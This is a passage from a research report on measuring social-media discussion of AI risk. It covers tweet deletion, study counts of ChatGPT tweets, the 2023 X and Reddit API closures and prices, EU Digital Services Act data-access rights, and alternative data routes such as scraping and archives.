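| 2020 | 100,000 | 54,000 |
| 2021 | 100,000 | 62,000 |
| 2022 | 100,000 | 75,000 |

Discussion would seem to have grown by about 60 percent in six years, mostly after 2020, even though it had stayed the same. The curve describes tweets in general, and AI-risk tweets may disappear at a different rate.

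Deletion may affect the counts in *Mapping AI ethics narratives* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses 539,743 English tweets from 2015 to 2022 with hashtags such as #AIethics. The count was low in 2015 and 2016, rose from 2017, peaked in early 2020, dipped and then stayed fairly level. If all eight years were collected at the start of 2023, older tweets would have had more time to be deleted, so a level count from early 2020 to mid-2022 would mean that the number originally posted fell by about 30 percent. The growth before 2020 is more reliable because deletion would account for only a small part of it, although some may come from people adopting the hashtags for a discussion they were already having.

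Deletion can't explain the sudden rise that Neri and Cozman found. If they collected their tweets in 2018, those from late 2014 were about four years old, and at that age the survival curve is so flat that tweets from consecutive quarters survive at nearly the same rate.

The two series also differ for 2015 and 2016, probably because they capture different discussions. Many people already associated AI with existential risk by then, but few used the ethics hashtags. None of the seven main topics Wei and colleagues identified is catastrophic risk, and their figures for the largest topic, law and ethics, conflict: it accounts for over 90 percent of tweets according to the text but 36.7 percent according to a table. Their overall count is therefore more useful than their breakdown by topic.

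### ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Academic API was still open, and several teams counted tweets about it. In *ChatGPT in education*, Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues (2023) found that daily tweets about ChatGPT rose from none to more than 550,000 by the end of January 2023. *Powerful tool or too powerful?* (Ng and Chow, 2024) covered the first three months after the release. The two papers' totals differ greatly from each other and from the number of ChatGPT tweets in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*.

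| Study | Period | Tweets collected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* | 30 November 2022 to 26 March 2023 | English tweets naming ChatGPT, without retweets | 2.1 million |
| Ng and Chow | 1 December 2022 to 1 March 2023 | English tweets containing "ChatGPT" | 4.3 million |
| Fütterer and colleagues | 30 November 2022 to 31 January 2023 | Tweets in all languages naming ChatGPT, including retweets, plus the surrounding conversations | 16.8 million |

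The shortest period has the largest total, eight times that of the longest. A chart of the three totals would wrongly show interest falling sharply during months when it was rising fast.

None of the three studies measured the share of tweets about catastrophic risk. Fütterer and colleagues came closest, using software to group about a million English tweets into 39 broad subjects. Emotional reactions such as "scary" and "insane" made up 1.56 percent, and job loss and ethical criticism made up 0.74 percent each. Extinction and loss of control were not among the subjects.

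Some tweets may have discussed catastrophic risks even though these aren't on the list. The software formed a topic only if it found at least 500 similar tweets among the 520,566 it was grouping, or about 0.1 percent. There may have been fewer than 500 about catastrophic risk, or the software may have put them under "AI in general", which held 11 percent of the tweets. People worried about extinction may also have written about "AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without naming ChatGPT.

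Ng and Chow instead identified the six days on which mentions jumped most sharply and read the most popular tweets from each. The tweets were about the initial hype, practical uses, exams and plagiarism, political and racial bias, moral thought experiments, and AI as a mirror of humanity. Catastrophic risk wasn't the main theme on any of the six days, but this method can't detect a subject that people discuss steadily if it never dominates a day.

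### The open letters of 2023

Two public statements in 2023 put catastrophic risk from AI in the news. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

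Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, examined tweets from 15 March to 12 April, about two weeks either side of the first letter's wide release. They found that use of the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" jumped on 28 March, when the main news outlets reported on the letter, and returned to its earlier level the next day. Retweets of a few influential accounts made up a large part of the spike. The average sentiment of the tweets barely changed.

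This daily evidence, which the 2014 claim lacks, supports only part of that claim. Prominent people can make a subject surge on Twitter, but this surge lasted a day, while Neri and Cozman describe a lasting change. Jess and Bayhan also studied a narrow group. Their searches combined "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" with "generative", "LLM" or "large language models", which mostly finds people who know the technical terms. A tweet saying "pause AI before it kills us" would not match. The resulting network had 1,323 accounts, and Twitter's API changes limited the study to one month.

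For *ChatGPT in the public eye* (2024), Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues collected 368,359 tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023, a period that includes both statements. Removing duplicates and tweets with no reactions left 178,416. They used ChatGPT to sort these into topics and put 28.25 percent under "Concerns" and 13.59 percent under "Ethics". These percentages don't show what share of all ChatGPT tweets were critical, because the search required both the product's name and an evaluative word from a list that included "fake", "wrong", "damage" and "dangerous".

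The "Concerns" topic was also mostly about other things, such as invented citations and offensive language. Cohen and colleagues noticed what they call existential concerns but did not count them, and their examples include the fear that ChatGPT will destroy human originality. From late March, the daily counts for "Concerns" and "Ethics" diverged from those for the other three topics, which stayed steady. The pause letter may have contributed, but Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy at about the same time. The data end five days after the extinction statement, too soon to show whether it had a lasting effect.

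### Which years can be compared

The best data for comparing months run from May 2020 to April 2023. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* used a live 10 percent sample of all tweets to count how many different users posted #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in English each week. Because the sample was collected live, later deletions did not lower the counts for the early months. The number of users stayed level until around December 2022 and then rose rapidly.

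That rise was in talk about AI generally, and some of it had little to do with AI because promoters had attached a fashionable hashtag to their own products. Cryptocurrency was the fastest-growing topic in late 2022, and "memecoins" and "binance" were among the words that most distinguished tweets after ChatGPT's release from those before it. The researchers could have used the same live sample to track posts about catastrophic risk over time, but they searched it only for the two general hashtags.

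The AI-ethics hashtags provide a consistent search rule for 2015 to 2019, but the count probably needs adjusting for deleted tweets. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) adds about 7.5 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 and compares them with surveys of about 1,000 people each in 2018 and 2021. It covers privacy, cybersecurity and trust in government, so its tweets can't fill the gap in the data on extinction. The only study of the period before 2015 is Neri and Cozman's, which covers years when Twitter was growing so fast that tweets on almost any subject would have increased.

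None of these studies tracks the share of AI tweets about catastrophic risk over time. The closest to a baseline is the 2019 hand count by Krafft and colleagues, which found eight such tweets out of 172. A researcher could have repeated the count for every year back to 2006 while the Academic API was open. Twitter ended free access in 2023, so 2022 is the last full calendar year in any of these collections.

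## How X and Reddit ended free data access in 2023

On 2 February 2023, about three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that free use of its API would end a week later. It postponed the change, and researchers lost free access during the spring. Reddit announced new terms in April, cut off the main archive of its posts in May and began charging large users in July. Both companies still supplied data, but anyone counting AI-risk posts now had to consider how many they could afford and what the contract allowed them to do with the data.

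### Twitter's new prices

The announcement, which MobileSyrup (2023) reproduced, promised a "paid basic tier" without naming a price and called Twitter's data "among the world's most powerful data sets". *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes Musk giving a different reason, that he wanted to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators".

Academics had expected an exemption. BetaNews' *Twitter delays the rollout of paid API access yet again* (2023) describes a mid-February email telling them they would have to pay too. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers and journalists, had already written an open letter asking Twitter to keep its data easily accessible. More than 100 institutions signed the letter, according to CITAP's *Twitter API access fees threaten research*. A US congressional letter (Office of Rep.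 Trahan, 2023) gave Twitter until 3 April to explain why it was changing academic access.

Twitter's new API prices came out in March. BetaNews' *New pricing for Twitter API access is astonishingly expensive* lists packages for large customers at $42,000 a month for 50 million tweets, $125,000 for 100 million, and $210,000 for the largest package. *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023) describes two tiers for everyone else. The free tier let software post up to 1,500 tweets a month but read none, while the Basic tier let it read 10,000 tweets a month for $100. Juneja, Morley and Floridi (2023) compared this with the 10 million tweets a month that academics could previously read for free, a thousand times as many. Twitter later added a Pro tier at $5,000 a month for one million tweets.

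These tiers fit badly with Musk's stated reason. Twitter kept posting free, although spammers need to post, and charged for reading, which researchers need to do to track spam. *New Twitter API Tiers* makes the same objection.

### The demand to delete data

In May, Twitter told researchers with contracts for the Decahose, the live 10 percent sample of all tweets, to either sign a new contract at $42,000 a month or delete their collected data by the end of the month. Some earlier contracts had cost only a couple of hundred dollars a month. Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won’t Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023) quotes an email telling those who declined that they "will need to expunge all Twitter data stored and cached in your systems".

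The story came from the British newspaper the i, and The Verge said in *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) that it could not verify the report. According to Neowin's *Twitter gives academics 30 days to delete Twitter data*, the original Decahose contract already required deletion, so Twitter was probably enforcing a term that universities had accepted.

These tweets were the worst ones to lose for a data series on AI risk discussion, because an archive search cannot recover tweets that users have since deleted. The deadline also fell one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk from AI, when a before-and-after comparison would have been most useful.

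### Reddit's fees and the June protest

Reddit published new API terms on 18 April 2023. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that Reddit's conversations were valuable for training AI and that Reddit should not give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. Access for academic and non-commercial research was to stay free.

From 1 July, Reddit charged heavy commercial users $0.24 per 1,000 requests. One request can return up to 100 posts, so a million posts would cost as little as $2.40, compared with $5,000 on Twitter's Pro tier. Non-commercial software could make 100 requests a minute for free. Price was therefore not what stopped researchers from counting Reddit posts.

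Reddit's API lists only about the latest 1,000 posts in a community and offers no complete search of older ones. Researchers who wanted, say, every post from 2021 that mentioned "superintelligence" used Pushshift, an independent archive that had copied Reddit posts and comments as people published them. Reddit cut off Pushshift on 1 May 2023 for breaking its API terms. In June it let the service return, but only for moderators it had approved to use for moderation. Researchers lost their general search, although copies of the older data continued to circulate.

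The protest that followed was mainly about apps. Christian Selig, developer of the popular Reddit app Apollo, calculated that his users' seven billion requests a month would cost him about $20 million a year. On 12 June, thousands of communities closed to the public, most for two days and some for much longer. Reddit kept the fees, and Apollo shut down at the end of the month.

The closures caused a false dip in any count of Reddit posts over time. If communities that normally supply half of all AI-risk posts (a hypothetical share) closed for two days, the daily count would halve, while the count for June would fall by about 3 percent. Because the dip came two weeks after the extinction statement, a daily chart could make attention to the statement seem to fade faster than it did.

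Reddit has since tested Reddit for Researchers, which offers data to approved academics for non-commercial work. In late 2025 it also began requiring approval for new API access, even when the data are free.

### Posts as training data

Reddit said openly that it wanted to charge for its data because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and ChatGPT had shown how much money that text could help to make. In early 2024 it told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, and Google was one of the buyers. Reddit also sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company's crawlers had accessed Reddit more than 100,000 times after July 2024, according to Roth, a reporter at The Verge.

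The evidence about Twitter's motives is less direct. In its February announcement, Twitter praised the value of its data but did not mention language models. In July 2023, Musk temporarily limited how many posts each user could read in a day and blamed scraping, including by AI companies. Two years later, X changed its developer agreement to forbid using its posts to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Roth suggests that X may have wanted to sell training rights, as Reddit had. X also had an AI business to protect, since Musk's company xAI had bought it in March 2025.

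That ban also affects people who only want to count posts. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained a model called RoBERTa as a classifier. If RoBERTa counts as a foundation model, training it on posts from X would break the agreement. Prompting a model to label posts involves no training, so the ban shouldn't apply.

### X's prices in late 2026

X has since replaced its fixed monthly plans with pay-per-use pricing. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), the last two plans cost $200 and $5,000 a month, so the entry price had doubled since 2023. *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (2026) dates the switch for new customers to 6 February 2026. OpenTweet (2026), which sells a posting service, says X moved the remaining $200 subscribers on 1 June.

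Customers now buy credits in advance. In July 2026, X charged $0.005 for each post and $0.01 for each user profile. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, found the same prices in October. X states that a customer can read up to 3 million posts a month and must negotiate an Enterprise contract to read more. According to X's *How billing works*, X charges again when a customer reads the same post on another day, so a team that checked the likes on each post after a day, a week and a month would pay for each post three times.

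Counting posts on X has become very cheap. X sells counts of the posts matching a query, back to 2006, without the posts themselves. One request costs one cent and returns daily counts for 31 days. A daily series for the phrase "AI extinction" over the platform's whole history would take about 244 requests and cost roughly $2.50. Before the closure, only approved academics could use this service, according to Twitter's *GET /2/tweets/counts/all*. In 2024, X's *API reference* listed it as available only to Pro and Enterprise customers, who paid at least $5,000 a month.

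The count service can't filter out irrelevant posts. Its totals may also differ from those of a search, because X removes some posts from search results but leaves them in the counts. If these include deleted posts, deletion would affect the counts less than the search results. A researcher could test this by comparing the two totals for several past years.

### What a million posts buys

Suppose a researcher searches for posts about AI in general and 1 percent of the results are about AI risk. The table shows how many AI-risk posts the researcher could collect in a month under each arrangement.

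| Access | Monthly price | Posts collected | AI-risk posts among them | Cost per AI-risk post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic API, before the closure | Free | 10 million | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Basic, 2023 | $100 | 10,000 | 100 | $1.00 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | $0.50 |
| Smallest Enterprise package, 2023 | $42,000 | 50 million | 500,000 | $0.08 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | $5,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | $0.50 |
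| Pay-per-use at the monthly limit, 2026 | $15,000 | 3 million | 30,000 | $0.50 |

With 100 AI-risk posts a month, chance moves the count by about 10 percent in either direction, so researchers on the Basic tier could not reliably detect a 20 percent rise from one month to the next. With 10,000 posts, this error falls to 1 percent.

ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots* reports that Timothy Graham and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology spent $7,800 of grant money in late 2023 on one million tweets about the first Republican primary debate. The sum is probably in Australian dollars, which would make it about US$5,000, close to the Pro price. Buying a million tweets every month would have cost US$60,000 a year.

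A million posts may also not cover the whole month, because search results arrive newest first. If the broad search matched 5 million posts in a 30-day month (another invented figure), the first million would go back only about six days. The sample would miss a controversy in the first week, and the researcher might conclude that the month had been quiet.

Sampling avoids this and costs far less. A researcher can get the month's total from the count service for a cent, then buy the posts from randomly chosen minutes throughout the month. A sample of 100,000 posts would cost $500 and contain about 1,000 AI-risk posts, with a chance error of around 3 percent. The true error would be somewhat larger, because posts from the same minute often react to the same news. A monthly series would cost $6,000 a year, which a modest grant could cover. The Pro tier made the same series ten times as expensive,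 because a customer who needed 100,000 posts had to pay for a million.

### Rules on counting, keeping and sharing posts

Some useful figures are hard to obtain lawfully even when they are cheap. X's *Developer Policy* forbids customers to measure use of the platform "for benchmarking, competitive, or commercial purposes", and gives the total number of posts per day as an example. Researchers would need that total to calculate what share of all posts on X discuss AI risk. An academic could argue that their purpose is none of the three, but the policy words the example as something developers should never do. Measuring AI risk's share of posts about AI is safer, since X advertises its count service for showing trends in particular subjects.

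The pay-per-use contract also has a vaguer clause, on monitoring and measurement, that treats results derived from using the API as confidential. Read literally, this could cover a published chart of AI-risk posts, though it seems aimed at people measuring the performance of X's service. The contract describes pay-per-use as a plan for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and lets X suspend a customer and require them to apply for an Enterprise plan.

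Customers who store posts must also delete any that disappear from X. A research team can keep its published totals, but over the years it loses some of the posts behind them and can't relabel the full set with a new classifier. The *Developer Policy* generally limits shared datasets to ID numbers, and academics need X's written approval to share those for research. The recipients must then buy the text themselves. At half a cent each, the 2.1 million ChatGPT tweets in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* would cost about $10,500 if they all still existed.

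X also requires anyone publishing findings from its data about behaviour that breaks its rules to get written permission first. This would apply to many studies that estimate how many AI-risk posts come from spam accounts.

Scraping would avoid the fees, but X forbids it without written consent. The terms in X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), effective from November 2024, also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms and accesses more than a million posts within 24 hours. That is 1.5 cents a post, three times the current API price. Scraping fewer posts still breaks the terms but doesn't trigger these damages.

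The Knight Institute (2024), a free speech organisation at Columbia University, called the clause disturbing and warned that it would stifle research. It linked the change to a case X had recently lost against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts. The court dismissed the suit because the only losses X could identify came from the group's protected speech. A fixed charge per post could give X another kind of loss to claim. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to the scraping rules in the latest version, in force since 9 October, and ConductAtlas' automated summary, *X Terms of Service*, still includes the $15,000 charge.

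### Studies that stopped

Before the closure, researchers warned in an open letter published by Nieman Lab that the new prices put more than 250 projects at risk, and The Verge reported that 76 long-term efforts would end. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research later surveyed 167 researchers and found that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter*. The Japan Times (2023) gives a similar total.

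The survey is better evidence than the forecasts, but it was run by a group campaigning for access, and researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer. It also groups cancelled studies with those that moved to another platform. But the 167 respondents were a small fraction of the people who used Twitter data, so the true number of affected projects was probably much higher than 100.

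For *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) collected 598 million tweets from the free 1 percent stream in the second half of 2022, and stopped when they lost academic access. Buying that many posts at the 2026 price would cost about $3 million. At the limit of 3 million posts a month, it would take more than 16 years.

No published study had been tracking AI-risk posts on Twitter month by month when free access ended. The closure removed the chance to build a monthly series from existing collections, such as the weekly counts in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* and the tweets that Anthis and colleagues gathered, both of which end in spring 2023.

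Researchers have since turned from petitioning the companies to seeking a legal right to data, which the European Union already grants to some of them. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a British taskforce's case for similar access and for legally protecting public-interest scraping.

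## Ways of obtaining platform data since 2023

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to platform data. This right covers only very large services and certain kinds of research, so people who want to count AI-risk posts also scrape web pages, ask users to donate their data, download unofficial archives or pay monitoring firms. The table compares these routes but leaves out X's pay-per-use API and the open stream from Bluesky, a smaller rival.

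| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | Main cost | Use for an AI-risk series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) | Non-commercial researchers studying certain risks in the EU | Public posts on very large platforms | Time spent applying | Good, if the platform keeps renewing access |
| Article 40(4) | Academics whom a regulator has vetted | Data that platforms don't publish | Long applications and strict data security | None so far |
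| Scraping | Anyone with the software, within the law | Whatever a site currently shows | Programming and repairs | Good for open forums, poor for X |
| Data donation | Researchers who can recruit volunteers | Volunteers' own histories | Recruitment and payments | Shows what volunteers watched or wrote |
| Unofficial Reddit archives | Anyone with enough storage | Old posts and comments | Storage and processing | Good, with legal and ethical doubts |
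| Monitoring firms | Paying customers | Counts and sometimes posts | Subscription | Hard to verify |

### Public data under Article 40

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and YouTube. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required them to give researchers any publicly accessible data on their sites, in real time where technically possible. The platforms judge the applications themselves. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and request only what they need.

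*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the European Commission, which enforces Article 40, expects platforms to provide the data free and says applicants don't need to hold a university post or be based in the EU. An independent researcher in California could therefore apply, but an AI company tracking its own reputation could not.

The European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Reddit had reported 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Until the new duties apply, researchers depend on access that Reddit grants voluntarily. Specialist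 forums are far too small for these duties to apply to them.

### Whether AI-risk research qualifies

Researchers may use Article 40(12) only for work that helps to detect, identify or understand "systemic risks in the Union". These risks arise from a platform or how people use it, and the law's examples include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public security, elections or civic debate. Humans losing control of AI is a different kind of risk, so an applicant studying posts about it would need to connect them to a risk on the platform, for example by examining whether fake accounts distort public debate about AI laws.

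X and the European Commission disagree about how closely research must relate to systemic risks in the EU. X turned down projects that were not "directly and exclusively" about those risks, and argued that research should examine how its systems work instead of how people misuse them. The Commission called this too narrow. It accepts studies of what people post, comparisons with countries outside the EU, and purely descriptive research.

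A proposal to count AI-risk posts would almost certainly fail under X's reading. A proposal to track how debate about AI regulation changes, and how much of it comes from fake accounts, has a reasonable chance under the Commission's reading. One that only promised to measure public interest in AI risk would be weaker. Marsh and Seiling also raise an unsettled question about the word "solely", which limits what researchers may do with the data. If a campaign group used a chart from an approved study in a fundraising letter, X might object that the data had served another purpose.

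### What happened to applicants

To find out how access worked in practice, Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers and interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. Thirty-one respondents had applied to X, which had accepted nine and refused nine. Most or all of the other 13 were still waiting. YouTube had accepted five of 11 applicants and refused none. Fifteen respondents had not applied to X because they found the process problematic, and 11 had not known that they could apply to YouTube for data.

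X accepted 29 percent of the applicants in the survey, but the Commission's decision gives an acceptance rate of 4.7 percent in May 2024. A public tracker described in *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) shows no applicant receiving direct access from X. The tracker relies on researchers who choose to share their correspondence, and those with a complaint have more reason to do so. The survey recruited through professional associations and research networks, so its applicants may have been unusually experienced. X may also have approved more people after May 2024. The Commission's figure is probably the most reliable for that date because the Commission had access to X's internal documents.

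The interviews help explain the refusals. One researcher who had used Twitter's earlier API to study climate debates applied to do similar work, and X replied that the application was incomplete or lacked detail. Another was refused on the ground that the research question fell outside the DSA, with no way to contest the decision. One applicant to Reddit's own programme never received an answer, and another learned of a rejection when a Reddit employee mentioned at a workshop that the company had made its decisions.

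*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that successful applicants to X could normally collect a million posts a month for six months. A data series lasting several years would therefore need repeated approvals, and one refusal could leave a gap. The European Commission found X's quotas too low but did not find the six-month limit unlawful.

### The fine against X

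On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failures in giving researchers access to data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements. X had approved no applications for access before 26 January 2024, about five months after the duty to provide it began, and told the Commission that three employees assessed them part-time. The Commission also objected to X's contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers.

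X appealed to the EU's General Court. In a statement quoted by the security company Bitdefender, X blamed "an incomplete and superficial investigation" and "a tortured interpretation" of the law. Its parent company, X.AI Holdings, filed its own case, arguing that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that are not there, according to the summary in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026).

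This argument has some force, since Article 40 does not mention cost. The Commission answers that charging for access, with no free alternative for researchers, unlawfully restricts the research the article is meant to support. X's confidentiality argument is harder to defend because, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, X sold equivalent access commercially.

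X.AI Holdings also objects to how the Commission decided who was liable. The Commission treated Musk and several of his companies as a single provider, and X.AI Holdings says it was not properly notified or shown all the evidence. The US government applied to support the challenge on 24 September 2026. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction and disregarding the legal separation between companies and their owners. The next day, a Commission spokesperson defended the EU's "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

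For researchers, the argument about Article 40(12) matters more than the one about liability. If the court decides that the Commission fined the wrong companies, it could cancel some or all of the fine without narrowing researchers' right to data. But if it decides that the Commission read the article too broadly, that right could become narrower on every large platform.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X had promised to provide free access, process applications faster and stop contractually prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the six-month plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted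 it after clarifying several points. When X updated its terms in October, it listed no such change to its scraping rules.

Even free access may be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri set up test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed them, and then looked for the same posts in the platforms' research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 percent of the Instagram posts. Between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. Meta has changed its definition of public content three times since launching its tool. Such a change can cause a *break*, a point where a series shifts because its source or rules changed, regardless of whether the discussion did.

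### Going to court for access

Researchers can also sue a platform themselves. In February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public posts until 30 June, without a quota, for a study of the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the winning side. X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that the non-profit was an activist organisation. The court rejected both arguments, which should help campaign groups that want to study posts about AI. It also held that researchers could sue where they are based instead of in Ireland, where X has its European company. Other German courts need not follow the ruling.

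Researchers can obtain an emergency order like this one only if waiting for an ordinary trial would seriously harm their work. An approaching election easily meets that test, but the same non-profit had lost an earlier case against X because it waited too long to sue. A monthly count of AI-risk posts has no comparable deadline, so a researcher whom X refused would probably face a full trial and could miss many months of live data while waiting.

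### Data that platforms don't publish

Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data. For AI-risk posts, the most useful data might be monthly totals that include posts since deleted, or the number of different people who saw a post. X and YouTube presumably hold these records, but researchers have to guess what data exists because the catalogues platforms must publish are still superficial.

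*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller on applying for platform data under the Act. She explained that applicants must belong to academic institutions, meet formal security standards, apply separately for each platform and show that they can't get the data publicly. National regulators decide on the applications, and most go to Ireland's regulator because most large platforms have their European base there.

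The data access route for vetted researchers opened fully in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features on platforms rather than users' discussion of AI risk. By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved none of the applications.

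### Scraping

Scraping means collecting data from a site's public pages with software instead of through its API. Researchers can write a program that opens pages one after another, or use a browser extension such as Zeeschuimer that records the posts they scroll past. Scraping needs no approval from the platform, but the software can stop working when the site changes its design or blocks automated visitors. Scraping also works poorly for collecting old posts. One researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that they would not trust long-term research based on scraping because comprehensive data are hard to obtain.

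A scraper may also collect a biased selection. If X's search page shows popular posts first and the software stops after 500, it will miss most of the less popular ones. Monthly runs would then mostly track popular AI-risk posts, and a change in how X ranks posts could look like a change in the discussion. Open forums are easier to scrape because their pages usually list every discussion in date order. One interviewee continued to scrape forums that required no login but knew that this could break a site's terms.

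American courts have been fairly lenient towards scraping public pages, though not towards every breach of a site's terms. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the main US anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In January 2024, a judge ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping by visitors who were not logged in. In May 2024, another judge dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to use contract law to control the copying of posts whose copyright it did not own.

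These rulings give the most protection to people who scrape without logging in, but X shows visitors without accounts only a small part of the discussion. The European Commission's decision goes further. Under it, platforms may not contractually forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, and researchers need not ask permission first. X could still detect and block their software, and they would then have to prove that they qualify. Google offers a safer arrangement for YouTube, which one interviewee had permission to scrape from a specified IP address.

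On a large platform, scraping may be most useful for checking an official source, as Bekavac and Palmieri did. For example, a researcher could collect a few hundred AI-risk posts from public pages every month and then search for them through the API. If the API returned 95 percent of them one month and 80 percent the next, missing data alone could cause a fall of about 16 percent in the number of AI-risk posts found through the API.

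### Donated data

In a data donation study, volunteers download their data from a platform and share some of it with researchers. EU law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and Google lets YouTube users export their viewing histories. Researchers usually provide software that removes unrelated information before the volunteers send the files. The main costs are building that software, recruiting volunteers and often paying them.

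Watch histories donated by volunteers can show how often they watched videos about AI risk, while a count of uploads shows only how many videos people made. Because the histories also list videos on other subjects, researchers can calculate what share of the volunteers' viewing was about AI risk. The histories can cover years before the study began, unless volunteers turned them off or deleted them.

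Even a large collection of volunteers' YouTube histories may contain few viewings of videos about AI risk. If 1,000 volunteers each watched 200 videos a month, and one video in 2,000 was about AI risk, their histories would contain 100 such viewings. Chance alone would change that number by about 10 percent in either direction. If one enthusiast accounted for 20 of the viewings and left the study, the count would fall by a fifth. Researchers can reduce this problem by also reporting how many volunteers watched at least one AI-risk video. However, people who share their histories may differ from those who refuse, so the results are better suited to comparisons within a stable group than to estimates for all YouTube users.

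### Unofficial Reddit archives

Copies of the data collected by Pushshift, the archive that Reddit cut off in 2023, still circulate online. Arctic Shift, a volunteer project, continued collecting posts and comments afterwards. Anyone can download the data, though the full collection takes up several terabytes.

These archives are useful for a time series on AI risk discussion because they reach much further back than Reddit's API. A researcher can apply the same search terms and classifier to every month, use the count of all posts as the denominator, and repeat the analysis when a better classifier appears. The archives also preserve many posts that users later deleted.

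Collection software sometimes misses posts, and projects may record deleted posts or votes differently. A researcher who combines Pushshift's and a successor's files into one series should first compare the months that both cover. Vote counts need particular care because a copy made minutes after a post is published misses later votes.

Reddit has not approved these archives for general research, and a university may object to using posts that users deleted. Reddit could also block the collectors. The existing files would still be useful for studying past years, but they couldn't extend a series into 2027.

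### Commercial monitoring firms

Companies such as Brandwatch sell "social listening" tools, which let customers search posts on many sites and chart the results. The customers are mainly businesses tracking what people write about their brands. A customer can search for "AI extinction" and get a chart within minutes, without applying to a platform for data access or writing any software.

Data bought from vendors can be useful. One researcher interviewed by Mimizuka and colleagues compared purchased TikTok data with data from TikTok's official API and found that the API sometimes returned too few video transcripts and sometimes too many. Another complained that vendors often lacked the necessary data or collected it less systematically than an API would.

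Customers usually can't inspect how a data firm collects posts, removes spam or estimates what it missed, which makes it difficult to build a long series from its data. If the firm added 500 forums in March, a chart of AI-risk posts across all its sources could jump even if people wrote no more than before. Looking at each platform separately would reveal that change, but not a new spam filter that the firm applies to X posts.

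Customers can test for some changes by saving the results for a past month and repeating the same search later. If a search for January posts returned 8,000 results when run in February and 10,000 when run in June, the firm has probably added sources or changed its rules, because deletions would only lower the count. An unchanged count is less informative, since the firm may have applied a new rule only to posts published after January.

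## View and engagement counts on X

View and engagement counts on X are hard to compare across years because X has changed what it counts as a view, how it chooses which posts to show, and who can see a like.

### What X counts as a view

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether in the home feed, in search results or on a profile. X's *About view counts* explains that authors' views of their own posts count, and that a person who sees a post on a computer and then on a phone adds two views. The definition mentions no minimum time, so scrolling past a post can count.

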